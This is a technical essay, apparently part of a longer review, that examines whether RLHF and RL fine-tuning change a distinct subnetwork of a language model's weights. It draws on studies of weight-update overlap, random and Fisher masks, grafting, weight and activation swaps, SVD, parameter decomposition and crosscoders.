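A correlation between weight change and performance is more informative than a ranking by size, but neither shows which changes cause the improvement. *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments Reveal How Data, Layer, and Training Factors Shape LLM Alignment Quality* (2025) compared many models after SFT and found that changes in accuracy correlated most strongly with weight changes about 60 per cent of the way through the layers. The changes in the middle layers may produce the gain, or better training data may both raise accuracy and change those layers more. Restoring the middle layers' old weights in a trained model and checking whether accuracy falls would help to distinguish these explanations.

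## Whether the changed weights form a distinct subnetwork

Mukherjee and colleagues observed that separate training runs from the same model change many of the same weights, and that training only those weights gives nearly the same result as training all of them. They concluded only that the set of changed positions carries over in part from one training setting to another. Balashov's suggestion about politeness, factuality and reasoning depends on a stronger conclusion that one might draw from the same observations, that the shared positions are also a functional unit, a part of the pretrained model that RLHF adjusts and whose function someone could identify.

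### Overlap between training runs

One-sided overlap is the share of the weights changed in one run that another run also changed. If I₁ and I₂ are the sets of positions that changed in runs 1 and 2, then

overlap from run 1's side = (number of positions in both I₁ and I₂) / (number of positions in I₁)

Suppose a model has 1,000 weights. Run 1 changes 200 of them and run 2 changes 300, with 120 in common. The shared weights are 60 per cent of those changed in run 1 and 40 per cent of those changed in run 2. If the changed positions were random in both runs, the expected figures would be 30 and 20 per cent, so the observed overlap is twice the chance level.

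Mukherjee and colleagues trained the SFT version of Tülu 3 8B with DPO under two random seeds. They then compared DPO on Tülu's preference data with DPO on mathematics data, which paired each correct solution with a randomly chosen wrong one. In a harder test, they started from a different model, Eurus-2 7B SFT, and changed the seed, the data and the algorithm together.

| Comparison | Overlap from each side (%) | Chance (%) | Ratio to chance |
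|---|---|---|---|
| Two random seeds | 60.5 and 60.6 | 36.7 and 36.7 | 1.65 |
| Preference data and mathematics data | 26.7 and 67.1 | 14.6 and 36.7 | 1.83 |
| DPO and PRIME, with different seeds and data | 59.1 and 33.2 | 23.0 and 12.9 | 2.57 |

The ratios are calculated from the paper's published percentages and do not appear in the paper. The ratio for DPO and PRIME is not comparable with the other two, because smaller masks allow a higher ratio. The maximum possible ratio is about 4.3 for DPO and PRIME and 2.7 for the others.

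The comparison between seeds and data matters most for Balashov's question. If the changed positions reflected what the model had learned, two runs on the same preference data should share more of them than a preference run and a mathematics run. They shared slightly fewer relative to chance (1.65 versus 1.83). This difference may be noise, since there was only one pair of runs of each kind, but there is no sign that the positions distinguish one task from another.

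Some of the overlap probably has nothing to do with learning. A small weight is more likely than a large one to show a change in bfloat16, and every run starts with the same weight sizes. Suppose half of a model's weights are small, and each run independently changes 60 per cent of the small ones and 10 per cent of the large ones. Each run then changes 35 per cent of all weights, but 53 per cent of the weights changed in one run also change in another, about 1.5 times the overlap expected by chance. Mukherjee and colleagues drew the random positions for their baseline uniformly, but a fair baseline would draw them from weights of similar size.

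Zhu and colleagues compared five models that different teams had trained from the same 1.5-billion-weight model, using different data and algorithms. They measured the Jaccard overlap between pairs of runs, which is the number of weights changed in both runs divided by the number changed in either. In the thirteenth layer, the average overlap for each of the seven large matrices was between 0.55 and 0.60, compared with 0.37 to 0.47 by chance. For the query matrix, it was 0.58, compared with 0.43 by chance. If both runs changed about the same number of weights, the query matrix values correspond to a one-sided overlap of roughly 73 per cent, compared with 60 per cent by chance.

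Zhu and colleagues call this agreement high, and it is clearly above chance. But these runs changed more than half of the weights in the layer, so any two of them were bound to share many positions. All five runs learned from verifiable rewards. Zhu and colleagues also examined two models trained on preferences, but did not check whether those two had changed the same positions.

### Bands in the weight matrices

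Zhu and colleagues mapped how many of the five runs had changed each weight and found that the weights changed in several runs clustered in bands. The bands ran along rows in the attention block's query, key and value matrices and along columns in its output matrix. Each band corresponds to a dimension inside an attention head. Some heads changed more than others, and so did some dimensions within a head.

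The bands appeared early in training. Between steps 240 and 1,200 of one run, the total number of changed weights grew, but the rows with the most changes stayed largely the same. Zhu and colleagues saw similar bands in a Llama and a Mistral model. The bands are better evidence of structure than the overlap figures, because a set of head dimensions is much closer to a working part of the network than a set of single weights. But nobody has shown that the dimensions in a band share a function.

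Zhu and colleagues explain the pattern with what they call the Three-Gate Theory. The theory begins with the fact that each step of RL changes the model's output probabilities only slightly. Even without an explicit KL penalty, clipping the ratio of new to old probabilities has this effect. If a step changes the probabilities by a KL divergence of at most K, the length of the weight update is at most about

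√(2K/μ)

where μ is the lowest curvature among the directions in which the update moves. Curvature here means how sharply the output probabilities respond to a change in the weights.

The next part of the theory concerns the shape of the pretrained matrices. Each has a few directions with large singular values, called principal directions, which have the most influence on its output. A standard theorem limits how far a small update can rotate them:

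sine of the rotation angle ≤ (size of the update) / (gap between neighbouring singular values)

With an update of size 0.02 and a gap of 2, the principal directions can rotate by at most about half a degree. Zhu and colleagues argue that a step with a limited effect on the outputs will tend to avoid these directions and make its larger changes elsewhere. Because pretraining fixed the directions, runs with different data should avoid the same ones. They add that rounding hides the smallest changes.

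The theorem limits how much a principal direction can rotate, but it does not predict which weights will change, so that has to be measured. Computing the curvature directly would have taken too much computation, so Zhu and colleagues used a proxy. They rebuilt each matrix from its largest singular values and called the largest entries of the result "principal weights". RL changed principal weights less often than chance would predict, and small weights more often.

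Rounding alone would produce much the same result, because principal weights tend to be large. Zhu and colleagues found that many of the principal weights that did change were small, which fits this explanation equally well.

This objection applies less to their comparison of singular values. RL left the leading singular values and directions almost unchanged, while SFT altered both noticeably. This held for a pair of 14-billion-weight models with similar mathematics scores. The leading values and directions were also nearly unchanged in versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct trained with DPO and a related preference method, SimPO. RLHF therefore seems to preserve the main structure of each matrix, though smaller learning rates may partly explain this.

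### Changing the positions without changing the function

The rotation experiment described earlier, in which the overlap fell to chance in the altered layers, also shows that a weight's position means little by itself. A head's value and output matrices share the dimensions of the value vector passed between them. Multiplying both matrices by a rotation R along those dimensions doesn't change the head's output, because R times its transpose is the identity matrix.

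If training changes the two value weights for some input by (0.002, 0) in a head with two value dimensions, one stored weight has changed. Rotating the head by 45 degrees turns the same change into (0.0014, 0.0014), which alters two stored weights but has the same effect on the head's output. The number and positions of the changed weights therefore depend on the coordinates in which pretraining happened to leave the layer.

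Zhu and colleagues rotated one layer, and in another they both rotated the weights and reordered the heads. In the reordered layer, matching by position would fail even if RL had changed the same heads in the same way. The layer that they only rotated gives a cleaner result, but it may still have learned the same thing as the original, and comparing positions cannot show whether it did.

### Retraining only the changed weights

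To test whether the changed weights are enough, Mukherjee and colleagues first trained a model normally and recorded which weights had changed. They then retrained the starting model with the same data and settings, but set the gradient to zero for all the weights that had not changed. The restricted model scored slightly higher than the ordinary one. With DPO, it averaged 41.9 per cent over five tests of reasoning, mathematics and science, compared with 40.3. With PRIME, it scored 72.2 per cent on a set of 500 mathematics problems, compared with 69.8. The paper gives no error bars, so the safest conclusion is that freezing the other weights did no harm.

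The two models also had similar weights, with 94.0 per cent matching to within 0.00001 for DPO and 90.5 per cent for PRIME. Much of this match is automatic, because weights outside the mask could not move in the restricted run and, by definition, barely moved in the ordinary one. If the DPO mask covered about 19 per cent of the weights, as in the public Tülu 3 8B model, then the 6 per cent that did not match are about a third of the weights in the mask.

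Every weight matched at a tolerance of 0.0001, but that test is too loose to show much. Mukherjee and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.0000005. A weight that takes 2,000 steps of that size in random directions typically ends up about 0.00002 from where it started, so most weights in the untrained model might also match at that tolerance.

Mukherjee and colleagues present their result as going beyond the lottery ticket hypothesis, which Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin proposed in 2019. Frankle and Carbin found that a large network contains small subnetworks, or "winning tickets", that can match the whole network's performance when trained alone. Researchers find these tickets by pruning away the other weights. The RL experiment freezes the other weights but keeps them in the model, so the changed weights are not a small network that could work alone. But Mukherjee and colleagues also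 claim that training only the subset gives nearly the same weights as training the whole model, not just the same score.

However, the experiment does not show that the model needs these particular weights. The mask comes from a finished run, so the restricted run can change exactly the weights that the ordinary run changed, and it is not surprising that it follows a similar path. A control would also have to train other sets of weights of the same size and find that they fail.

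### Random masks

In *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis*, Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov (2026) drew 20 random masks, each selecting 1 per cent of the weights in every matrix, and used GRPO to train only those weights in small Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights. The tasks were school-level and competition mathematics and sorting names alphabetically. Nearly all of the masks matched or exceeded ordinary training, although any two had a Jaccard overlap of about 0.005, as expected by chance. Performance remained steady in most cases with as few as 0.05 per cent of the weights but dropped sharply at about 0.01 per cent.

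Their explanation is that only a few directions matter for the model's output probabilities, and each involves a very large number of weights. They estimated that about 44 directions accounted for most of the variation in the smaller model's gradients on the sorting task. A random set of several million weights can then produce almost any change needed to increase the reward.

Suppose a score depends equally on 1,000 weights and rises by 1 for each unit that any of them moves. To raise the score by 1, training can move all 1,000 weights by 0.001 each or any 10 of them by 0.1 each. Using a hundredth of the weights requires movements a hundred times as large. Adewuyi and colleagues needed almost exactly that adjustment in their learning rate, which was 0.000001 for ordinary training, 0.0001 for masks with 1 per cent of the weights and 0.001 for masks with 0.1 per cent.

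These experiments used models with at most 1.5 billion weights, trained them for only 100 to 150 steps, and rewarded only checkable answers, so they do not show that a random 1 per cent of weights could learn politeness from preferences. Training also collapsed more often with random masks. Adewuyi and colleagues suspect that a random mask might damage more of what the model learned in pretraining, but they did not test this. Training with a random mask may therefore produce a worse model even when it matches ordinary training on the rewarded task.

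### Why some masks work better than others

Random masks sometimes do worse than carefully chosen ones. Before any RL, Zhang and colleagues ranked the weights of Qwen3-1.7B-Base by Fisher information, which measures how sensitive the model's answers are to each weight. Training only the top 0.1 per cent gave 85 per cent of the improvement from ordinary training, and training only the top 5 per cent gave 99 per cent. Random masks of the same size did clearly worse at every size tested.

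This doesn't necessarily contradict the results with random masks. Most weights in a random mask have low sensitivity, so they may need larger steps to have the same effect, and the comparison depends heavily on how well the learning rate suits each mask. The Fisher result also offers little support for inferring a weight's function from its position, because the ranking for a given model and set of prompts is the same whatever the reward. A reward for courtesy and a reward for brevity would select the same weights. High sensitivity makes a weight useful for changing the model's answers in general. Zhang and colleagues write that the set of weights that supports learning "need not be unique".

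Zhu and colleagues also built masks from the pretrained weights to test their theory. The scores below are averages over four mathematics benchmarks for the same 1.5-billion-weight model.

| Weights trained | Share of weights (%) | Score after 320 steps | Score after 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 57.4 | 58.6 |
| Principal weights | 50 | 53.8 | 55.4 |
| All except principal weights | 50 | 55.4 | 56.9 |
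| Small weights | 59 | 56.7 | 57.8 |
| Small or non-principal weights | 74 | 56.2 | 58.4 |
| Random | 74 | 55.3 | 56.9 |

Training only the principal weights gave the lowest score, as the theory predicts. But the mask that the theory recommends, which trains small or non-principal weights, beat a random mask of the same size by only 0.9 points after 320 steps and 1.5 points after 500. Nearly all of the difference at 500 steps comes from one benchmark, the 2024 AIME competition, which has 30 problems. On the other three benchmarks, the two masks scored almost the same. The choice of weights seems to affect how efficiently the model learns, but no one set seems to be necessary.

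The optimiser also affects which weights change. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Adam?*, trained models on verifiable rewards with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), a simpler method than Adam. They found that SGD performed well and changed very few of the weights, although nothing in the objective encouraged sparse updates. They attribute the sparsity partly to SGD's lack of adaptive learning rates. Adam adapts the learning rate for each weight, which largely evens out how far weights with large and small gradients move. SGD multiplies every gradient by the same learning rate, so a weight with a gradient of 0.001 moves a thousandth as far as one with a gradient of 1.

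The set of changed weights is more naturally seen as partly a result of how the developer trained the model. If the updated subnetwork were the location of reasoning, reasoning would occupy fewer weights when the developer used SGD.

### Positions, directions of change and behaviour

Two training runs can change the same weights in different ways. In *Sparsity Curse*, Wu and colleagues studied two pairs of models, one with 1.5 billion weights per model and the other with 7 billion. Within each pair, they compared the updates that RL made from the same starting point. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two updates point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. In nearly every layer, the updates were close to right angles, although all four models had learned mathematics.

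The text gives no exact cosine similarities, and small values would matter here. Two random updates to a million weights typically have a cosine similarity within about 0.001 of zero, so a similarity of 0.05 would be far above chance but would look close to a right angle on a graph. The models in each pair also came from different teams. Comparing two runs that differ only in random seed would show how much of the difference comes from chance.

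The model DeepScaleR appears in both this comparison and the five-run comparison by Zhu and colleagues, so runs from that starting model likely change the same weights more often than chance predicts, but in largely unrelated ways.

Two weight updates can match in position, direction or effect on behaviour without matching in all three. For example, suppose a model has four weights, and its politeness score rises by 1 for each unit that any weight increases.

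| Update in run 1 | Update in run 2 | Same positions? | Cosine similarity | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1, 0, 0) | (−2, 6, 0, 0) | Yes | 0 | +4 in both |
| (2, 2, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 2, 2) | No | 0 | +4 in both |
| (3, 1, 0, 0) | (−3, −1, 0, 0) | Yes | −1 | +4 and −4 |

Two models can become equally polite through changes to the same weights or to entirely different ones. Changes to the same weights can also make one model polite and the other rude. How much their sets of changed weights overlap therefore cannot establish whether the models learned the same thing.

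Wu and colleagues found that merging the weights of models trained by RL reduces accuracy, which is a practical consequence of the near right angles. They interpret the angles as a sign that each run finds its own shortcut. That is possible, but the same angles would appear if the runs had reached one solution through different combinations of interchangeable weights.

### From positions to components

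A defender of the subnetwork could reply that random masks show only that a model can learn the same things by changing other weights. Ordinary training still changes a particular set of weights, and the bands and the Fisher results suggest that this set has some structure. The weights a model used to learn politeness can be meaningful even if other weights would have worked. For example, training a model with a random 1 per cent mask changes only that 1 per cent of its weights, so restoring their old values would undo everything the model learned.

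This reply is right about any single trained model. Researchers can still ask which of its changes make it polite, and the answer may be informative even if another run would give a different one. But accepting the reply means giving up the idea that the pretrained model contains one special set of weights for RLHF to adjust. It also means that the changed weights as a whole have no function more specific than producing everything the model learned in that run. To find the changes that make the model polite, researchers have to divide the update into parts, and the evidence on overlap does not indicate how.

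Single weights are a poor unit for defining a subnetwork, because a rotation can spread one change over many weights without altering what the model does. Such a rotation doesn't change an attention head's total contribution to the residual stream or the output of a whole layer. The questions are then which of these components the trained model's politeness depends on, whether restoring a component's pre-RLHF weights removes the politeness and little else, and whether the same component has that effect in a second training run.

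## Finding the weights that carry a behaviour by swapping and decomposing them

Suppose RLHF has made a model more polite, and researchers suspect that one part of the weight update is responsible. They can test this with hybrid models, which combine weights from before and after training. The suspected change carries the politeness if it is necessary, sufficient and specific. It is necessary if restoring the old values of those weights removes the politeness. It is sufficient if copying their new values into the old model produces the politeness. It is specific if these swaps leave the model's other behaviours unchanged.

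Necessity and sufficiency are usually matters of degree. Let B be a score for the behaviour, θ⁰ the old weights, θ¹ the new weights and Δ the changes in the part under test. Then

share gained by adding the part = [B(θ⁰ + Δ) − B(θ⁰)] / [B(θ¹) − B(θ⁰)]

share lost by reverting the part = [B(θ¹) − B(θ¹ − Δ)] / [B(θ¹) − B(θ⁰)]

The whole update scores 1 on both by definition, so a high score is informative only for a part much smaller than the whole.

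Reverting one part of the new model gives the same hybrid as adding every other change to the old model. So if researchers split an update into attention changes and feed-forward changes, they need only two hybrids to measure each part's share both by adding it to the old model and by reverting it in the new one.

### A worked example with two hybrids

The table gives invented politeness scores for three imaginary updates. Each score is the percentage of replies that a judge rates as polite.

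| Model | Additive update | Interacting update | Redundant update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Attention changes only | 40 | 25 | 75 |
| Feed-forward changes only | 60 | 30 | 78 |
| New model | 80 | 80 | 80 |

In the additive update, attention contributes 20 points and the feed-forward blocks contribute 40, whichever a researcher adds first.

In the interacting update, changing attention alone adds 5 points and changing the feed-forward blocks alone adds 10, together 25 per cent of the improvement. But reverting attention removes 50 points and reverting the feed-forward blocks removes 55, together 175 per cent of the improvement. The totals differ because 45 points appear only when both changes are present. This could happen if the attention changes brought information about the user's tone to the start of the reply and the feed-forward changes turned that information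 into courteous wording.

In the redundant update, either part alone produces nearly all of the politeness, so reverting one lowers politeness by at most 5 points. A researcher who tested only whether each part was necessary would conclude that neither matters much.

The credits add up if we average each part's contribution over the orders in which the parts can go in. In the interacting update, attention adds 5 points if it goes in first and 50 if it goes in second, an average of 27.5. The feed-forward blocks average 32.5, which brings the total to 60. These averages, called Shapley values in game theory, are useful for dividing up the credit, but they don't show that neither part works alone.

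The scale of the score can also create an apparent interaction. Suppose the log-odds of a polite reply start at −4, and the attention update adds 2.5 and the feed-forward update adds 3. The probability of a polite reply is then 2% for the old model, 18% with the attention update, 27% with the feed-forward update and 82% with both. The two updates look dependent on each other in percentages, although their effects add exactly in log-odds. The interacting update in the table still shows an interaction in log-odds, where its parts add 0.29 and 0.54 separately but 2.77 together.

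### Grafting selected weights

The idea of copying selected weights from a trained model into its parent predates the work on RL sparsity. Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, call it grafting. For a mask γ,

grafted model = γ × θ¹ + (1 − γ) × θ⁰

so each weight with a one in the mask takes its new value and every other weight keeps its old value. To find a good mask, they started from the weights that had changed most, treated each entry of the mask as an adjustable number between 0 and 1, and took 100 gradient steps to improve the grafted model's performance on the task. The weights themselves received no further training.

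They applied this to RoBERTa-base, an older model with roughly 100 million weights, after fine-tuning it on 13 classification tasks such as judging the sentiment of a review. Grafting 0.01 per cent of the weights, fewer than 8,500, recovered over 95 per cent of the fine-tuned model's accuracy. With so few weights grafted, the learned masks did much better than random masks or masks that selected the weights fine-tuning had changed most.

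The 95 per cent is a share of the fine-tuned model's accuracy, which gives a higher figure than a share of the improvement would. On QNLI, a yes-or-no test of whether a sentence answers a question, the fine-tuned model scored 88.0 per cent and the graft scored 84.7, or 96 per cent of the fine-tuned score. If the model had scored 50 per cent by guessing before fine-tuning, the graft would have recovered 91 per cent of the improvement.

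The result also depended on the optimiser, which was SGD in the main experiments. After single-task training with AdamW, a close relative of Adam, no small graft worked well unless training also penalised the total movement of the weights. RLHF normally uses Adam without such a penalty, so there is little reason to expect equally small grafts to work on RLHF models.

Panigrahi and colleagues trained one model on eight datasets at once and found the closest match to Balashov's picture of separate weights for separate functions. The masks for different tasks hardly overlapped, and a graft for one task helped mainly that task and a few similar ones. This held even with AdamW. But every task was a classification problem with a right answer. Politeness affects the wording of almost any reply, so it may not separate from other behaviours as neatly.

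### Swapping heads, neurons and layers

Swapping whole components avoids searching through millions of separate weights. In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) copied one attention head or feed-forward neuron at a time from an instruction-tuned Llama model into its base model. For a neuron, they copied all the weights leading into and out of it. For a head, they copied only the query and output matrices, because several heads can share the same keys and values.

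One study used six instructions that a program can check, such as writing entirely in capitals or using no commas. For each instruction, averaging the difference in the instruction-tuned model's residual stream between prompts with and without it gave a direction. A component's score was the share of the gap between the two models along this direction that its new weights closed.

Disabling a few heads in the middle layers, a test of necessity, sharply reduced performance on the instruction to write in capitals. Restoring only those heads in the base model, a test of sufficiency, recovered little of the behaviour. Sun and colleagues conclude that these heads pass the instruction on but are not its source. The neurons found by copying weights, mostly in early layers, scored higher on both tests. Disabling a fairly small set of them made performance collapse abruptly, but no single neuron accounted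 for the behaviour, so testing neurons one at a time would have underestimated their importance.

The neurons were also partly specific to each instruction. Restoring the top 2,000 early neurons for one instruction usually helped that instruction most and had smaller effects on the other five.

Testing every neuron in the model with 3 billion weights took about 25 hours. The shortcut given earlier, which sums sensitivity times change, took about six seconds. The top 1,000 neurons from the two methods overlapped by 80 per cent in that model but by only 49 per cent in a model with 13 billion weights. The shortcut can therefore help choose candidates for a real swap, but it cannot replace the swap.

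Larger swaps have been more common in models trained with task rewards. *The Low-Rank Structure of VLA Reinforcement Learning* applies the two-hybrid design to robot-control models.

This 2026 paper reports tests on three models, using hybrids that combine weights from before and after RL. One set of hybrids kept only the new weights of the modules that process the timestep, and the other kept only the new attention and feed-forward weights. The timestep modules hold 15 to 28 per cent of the weights, but keeping their changes preserved more of the gain from RL than keeping all the other changes.

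### Splitting an update into ranked directions

Singular value decomposition (SVD) lists the rank-1 pieces of an update, with their singular values σ, in order of size:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each piece has a read direction v and a write direction u. It adds u to the output in proportion to how far the input points along v. For an input x, the first piece adds σ₁(v₁ · x)u₁.

Researchers can keep only the largest pieces to test whether they are enough to produce the behaviour, or remove them to test whether they are necessary. In the robot-control models, keeping only the top four directions of the timestep modules' updates preserved most of the performance, and removing those directions eliminated most of it.

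Some write directions can also be interpreted as words. The attention output matrix and the last feed-forward matrix write to the residual stream, so multiplying their write directions by the unembedding matrix gives a score for every token. If "please", "thanks" and "glad" scored highest, the piece would promote polite words whenever the input pointed along its read direction, and the lowest-scoring tokens whenever the input pointed the opposite way.

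This works less well for early layers because later layers transform what the early ones write. Sun and colleagues found that the outputs of neurons in later layers corresponded more directly to recognisable tokens than those of neurons in early layers. Query, key and value matrices do not write to the residual stream, so their directions cannot be read directly in this way.

SVD can also produce pieces that mix functions together. Suppose an update promotes "thanks" after a compliment and "sorry" after a complaint, with equal strength. The two read directions are at right angles, but the write directions have a cosine similarity of 0.6. SVD requires write directions at right angles, so it produces one piece that promotes both words and another, half as strong, that promotes one word and suppresses the other.

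### Parameter decomposition

Parameter decomposition tries to split a model's weights into pieces that match its separate computations, without requiring the pieces to be at right angles to each other. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey, 2026) applied a method developed at the company Goodfire to a four-layer model with 67 million weights. The method split the model's 24 attention and feed-forward matrices into 38,912 rank-1 pieces, of which about 10,000 were in use.

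The method splits the model's weights into pieces that must add up to the original weights. A second network estimates which pieces matter for each input, and it is trained to select as few as possible. The model's output must stay nearly the same when the method removes any combination of the unselected pieces, fully or partly. An adversarial search looks for the combinations whose removal changes the output most. On average, the model needed 205 pieces at each token position.

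The adversarial search for harmful combinations greatly increases the number of pieces needed to explain a prediction. After "The princess lost", the model gave "her" a probability of 0.586. Keeping only six pieces raised this to 0.895, but the probability fell below 0.0005 when the search could choose how much of each of the other pieces to keep. A more robust account needed 150 pieces, probably because many of them suppress other words.

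Braun and colleagues think this problem affects much of the research that identifies subnetworks by masking. It is a reason to be cautious about Panigrahi and colleagues' grafts, which were better calibrated than the fine-tuned model and sometimes about 5 points more accurate on unfamiliar data. Panigrahi and colleagues suggest that the grafts capture the core of the skill. The search may instead have found a subset of weights that does the task better than the full model, and so doesn't fully explain how the full model does it.

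Braun and colleagues also found an interaction like the one in the worked example. Removing one feed-forward piece lowered the probability of a closing angle bracket from 0.547 to 0.158, removing another lowered it to 0.243, and removing both lowered it to 0.046. The two separate drops add up to 0.693, which is more than the original probability. In the attention layers, most pieces spanned several heads, so swapping single heads could split one computation between hybrids.

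Braun and colleagues tested whether they could use a write direction to control a word, deliberately choosing an easy case. They took a piece of the model's weights that was active at the start of emoticons and pointed its write direction towards the letter "o". The edited model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces. A LoRA correction trained on 947 examples did the same with fewer side effects.

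The decomposed model had only been pretrained, and there appears to be no published parameter decomposition of an RLHF update. One obstacle is scale, since the model is far smaller than the chat models people use. The decomposition also fails under a longer adversarial search, so some pieces classed as irrelevant still matter in combination.

### Controls for a swap

A hybrid may become less polite because the swap has damaged it. Researchers therefore need to compare each swap with an equal number of random changes of the same size. For RLHF, they should draw the random weights from those that changed, because a random sample of all weights would be mostly unchanged ones, and copying those does nothing. Heads and layers also differ by depth. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, takes each random head from the same layer as the selected head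 it replaces.

Lee, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models*, show why a swap should be compared with both the unmodified model and the random swaps. They copied a span of neighbouring layers from reasoning-trained models into instruction-tuned models with the same architecture, choosing each span by how much its internal representations had changed on a set of mathematics problems. Average accuracy on three mathematics tests rose by 3.2 to 5.1 percentage points, whereas copying equally wide spans that did not overlap the chosen one lowered it. A comparison with random spans alone would have overstated the gain by including the accuracy those spans lost.

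Swapping in the chosen spans preserved 91.9 per cent of the answers that the models already had right, compared with 82.2 per cent for the non-overlapping spans. Spans picked because their weights had changed most did worse than the chosen spans in all 18 comparisons, which is further evidence that the size of a change is a poor guide to its effect. One complication is that each swap removed some instruction tuning as well as adding reasoning training, because the receiving model was not the reasoning model's parent.

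Testing whether a swap affects only one behaviour requires measuring several behaviours on the same hybrid. A study of politeness might also measure factual accuracy, refusals, fluency and reply length, since longer replies have more room for courtesies. Lee and colleagues found that their swaps changed accuracy on a trivia test by between −5.0 and +2.8 points and made solutions longer. Forcing unmodified models to write longer solutions did not consistently produce the gains, so length alone is unlikely to explain them.

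Lee and colleagues generated answers in three separate runs, which measures how much one hybrid's answers vary from sampling. Researchers would have to repeat the RLHF with several seeds, and then the swaps, to learn whether politeness ends up in the same component each time.

Even a well-controlled swap may find only the weights that trigger a behaviour. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) edited a base model's weights to make a particular opening phrase more likely. Accuracy rose by a similar amount to when they supplied the phrase directly. The edit was enough to improve accuracy, but the base model already had the ability to continue from that phrase.

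### The lack of swaps on preference-trained models

Few published studies swap weights between a language model just before preference training and the same model just after it. Sun and colleagues' instruction-tuned models combine the effects of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and later training. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) uses suitable hybrids, which take either all their attention weights or all their feed-forward weights from a safety-trained model, and locates refusal mainly in the feed-forward blocks and the middle of the network. But the name of one of its two safety-trained models ends in "sft", so that model's changes may come from SFT.

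*Alignment is Localized* (2025) compares a base model with a version trained by DPO and locates the effect of that training in the middle layers, but it swaps activations rather than weights between the models. It covers only one pair of models, with about a billion weights each.

Other experiments restrict which layers can learn. In *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025), preference training of Llama 3.1 8B worked much better when it changed only the bottom layers than when it changed only the top ones. In *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?* (2026), freezing the late layers of a model that processes images and text removed the gains from RL. These results indicate where training can produce an improvement, but training without such restrictions may produce it in other layers.

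The missing experiment could start without new training, because the SFT and DPO checkpoints of Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 are public and building a hybrid only involves copying weights. A model with 32 layers has 64 attention and feed-forward blocks, so it would take 128 hybrids to add each block's DPO changes alone to the SFT model and to revert each block alone in the DPO model. Testing every pair of blocks for interactions would take another 2,016 in each direction. Researchers could then score all the hybrids for politeness, accuracy and refusal, and repeat the most promising swaps on models trained with other seeds.

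## Finding what changed by comparing activations and generating descriptions

Researchers can use a weight swap to test whether part of an update is responsible for politeness, but they must first choose the behaviour and a way to score it. Comparing activations (the values a model computes as it runs) between the old and new models can suggest what changed before they choose. It can also reveal effects that are hard to see in the weights, because many small weight changes can add up to one large shift in activations.

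Each output of a weight matrix is a sum of inputs multiplied by weights. Suppose an output has 4,096 inputs, each either 1 or -1, and training changes each of its weights by 0.0001. The output rises by about 0.41 if every change has the same sign as its input, but typically moves by only about 0.006 if the signs are unrelated. These two updates affect the output very differently, even though they change the same number of weights and have the same Frobenius norm. At any one token position, the gradient for these weights is proportional to their inputs, so training tends to produce changes that align with the inputs from text like the training data.

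Activations in the residual stream are also unaffected by the rotations inside attention heads that alter the list of changed weights. However, activations depend on the text the models process. If RLHF changed how a model responds to insults, comparing the two models on encyclopedia articles might not reveal the change.

### Copying activations between models

In activation patching between model versions, researchers run both models on the same prompt and record the output of a component, such as an attention head, in the first model. They then replace the same component's output in the second model with the recorded one. If the second model now behaves more like the first, the copied output carries some of the difference between them.

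*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024) introduced this method to study how models keep track of objects. The model read a list of sentences placing an apple in box F, a computer in box Q and so on, then had to complete "Box F contains the". Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues found 72 attention heads that do this in Llama 7B, then tested the same heads in three models fine-tuned from it by replacing the output of every other head with its average and leaving the feed-forward blocks unchanged.

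| Model | Further training | Accuracy of full model (%) | Accuracy with only the 72 heads (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | None | 66 | 66 |
| Vicuna 7B | User conversations | 67 | 65 |
| Goat 7B | Arithmetic, with LoRA | 82 | 73 |
| FLoat 7B | Arithmetic, all weights | 82 | 72 |

Random sets with the same number of heads scored about zero. Copying the identified heads' activations from the fine-tuned models into Llama improved its performance. Prakash and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mainly enhanced an existing mechanism.

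The table supports a weaker version of that conclusion. The 72 heads recover almost 90 per cent of the arithmetic models' accuracy, but only 38 to 44 per cent of their improvement over Llama. When Prakash and colleagues searched the two arithmetic models separately, they found circuits of 175 heads that roughly contained the original 72. Training seems to have strengthened the original mechanism and added more heads to it. None of this training was RLHF, so the result only suggests how RLHF might work.

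Patching activations can also identify different parts of the model than swapping weights does. Suppose RLHF changed only layer 3, and a head in layer 20 uses layer 3's output. The head's weights are identical in both models, so copying them would transfer nothing, while copying the head's output could transfer the whole behaviour. Patching therefore shows where a difference appears in the computation, which may be far from the weights that caused it.

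### A shared dictionary of features for two models

The output of a single component can mix many concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a small network designed to separate them. It rebuilds each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary, and its training balances accuracy against the number of vectors used. Ideally, each vector, or feature, corresponds to one recognisable concept.

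A crosscoder builds one dictionary for two models. For a text x, it rebuilds the activations as

base activation ≈ f₁(x)b₁ + f₂(x)b₂ + … + a constant

chat activation ≈ f₁(x)c₁ + f₂(x)c₂ + … + a constant

Each feature has the same strength f in both models, but each model has its own vector for that feature. If a feature's base vector b has length zero and its chat vector c does not, the feature appears to exist only in the chat model.

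In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and found that many of these "chat-only" features were not actually chat-only. They traced the problem to the standard training penalty, which for each feature is proportional to its strength times the combined length of its two vectors.

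This penalty can shrink a base vector to zero even when the base model has the concept. Suppose a concept contributes 1.0 to the chat activation and 0.4 to the base activation, and the penalty is 0.8 per unit of length. The best length L for each vector minimises

(contribution − L)² + 0.8L

which gives 0.6 for the chat vector and 0 for the base vector. The feature looks exclusive to the chat model, although the base model has it at 40 per cent of the strength.

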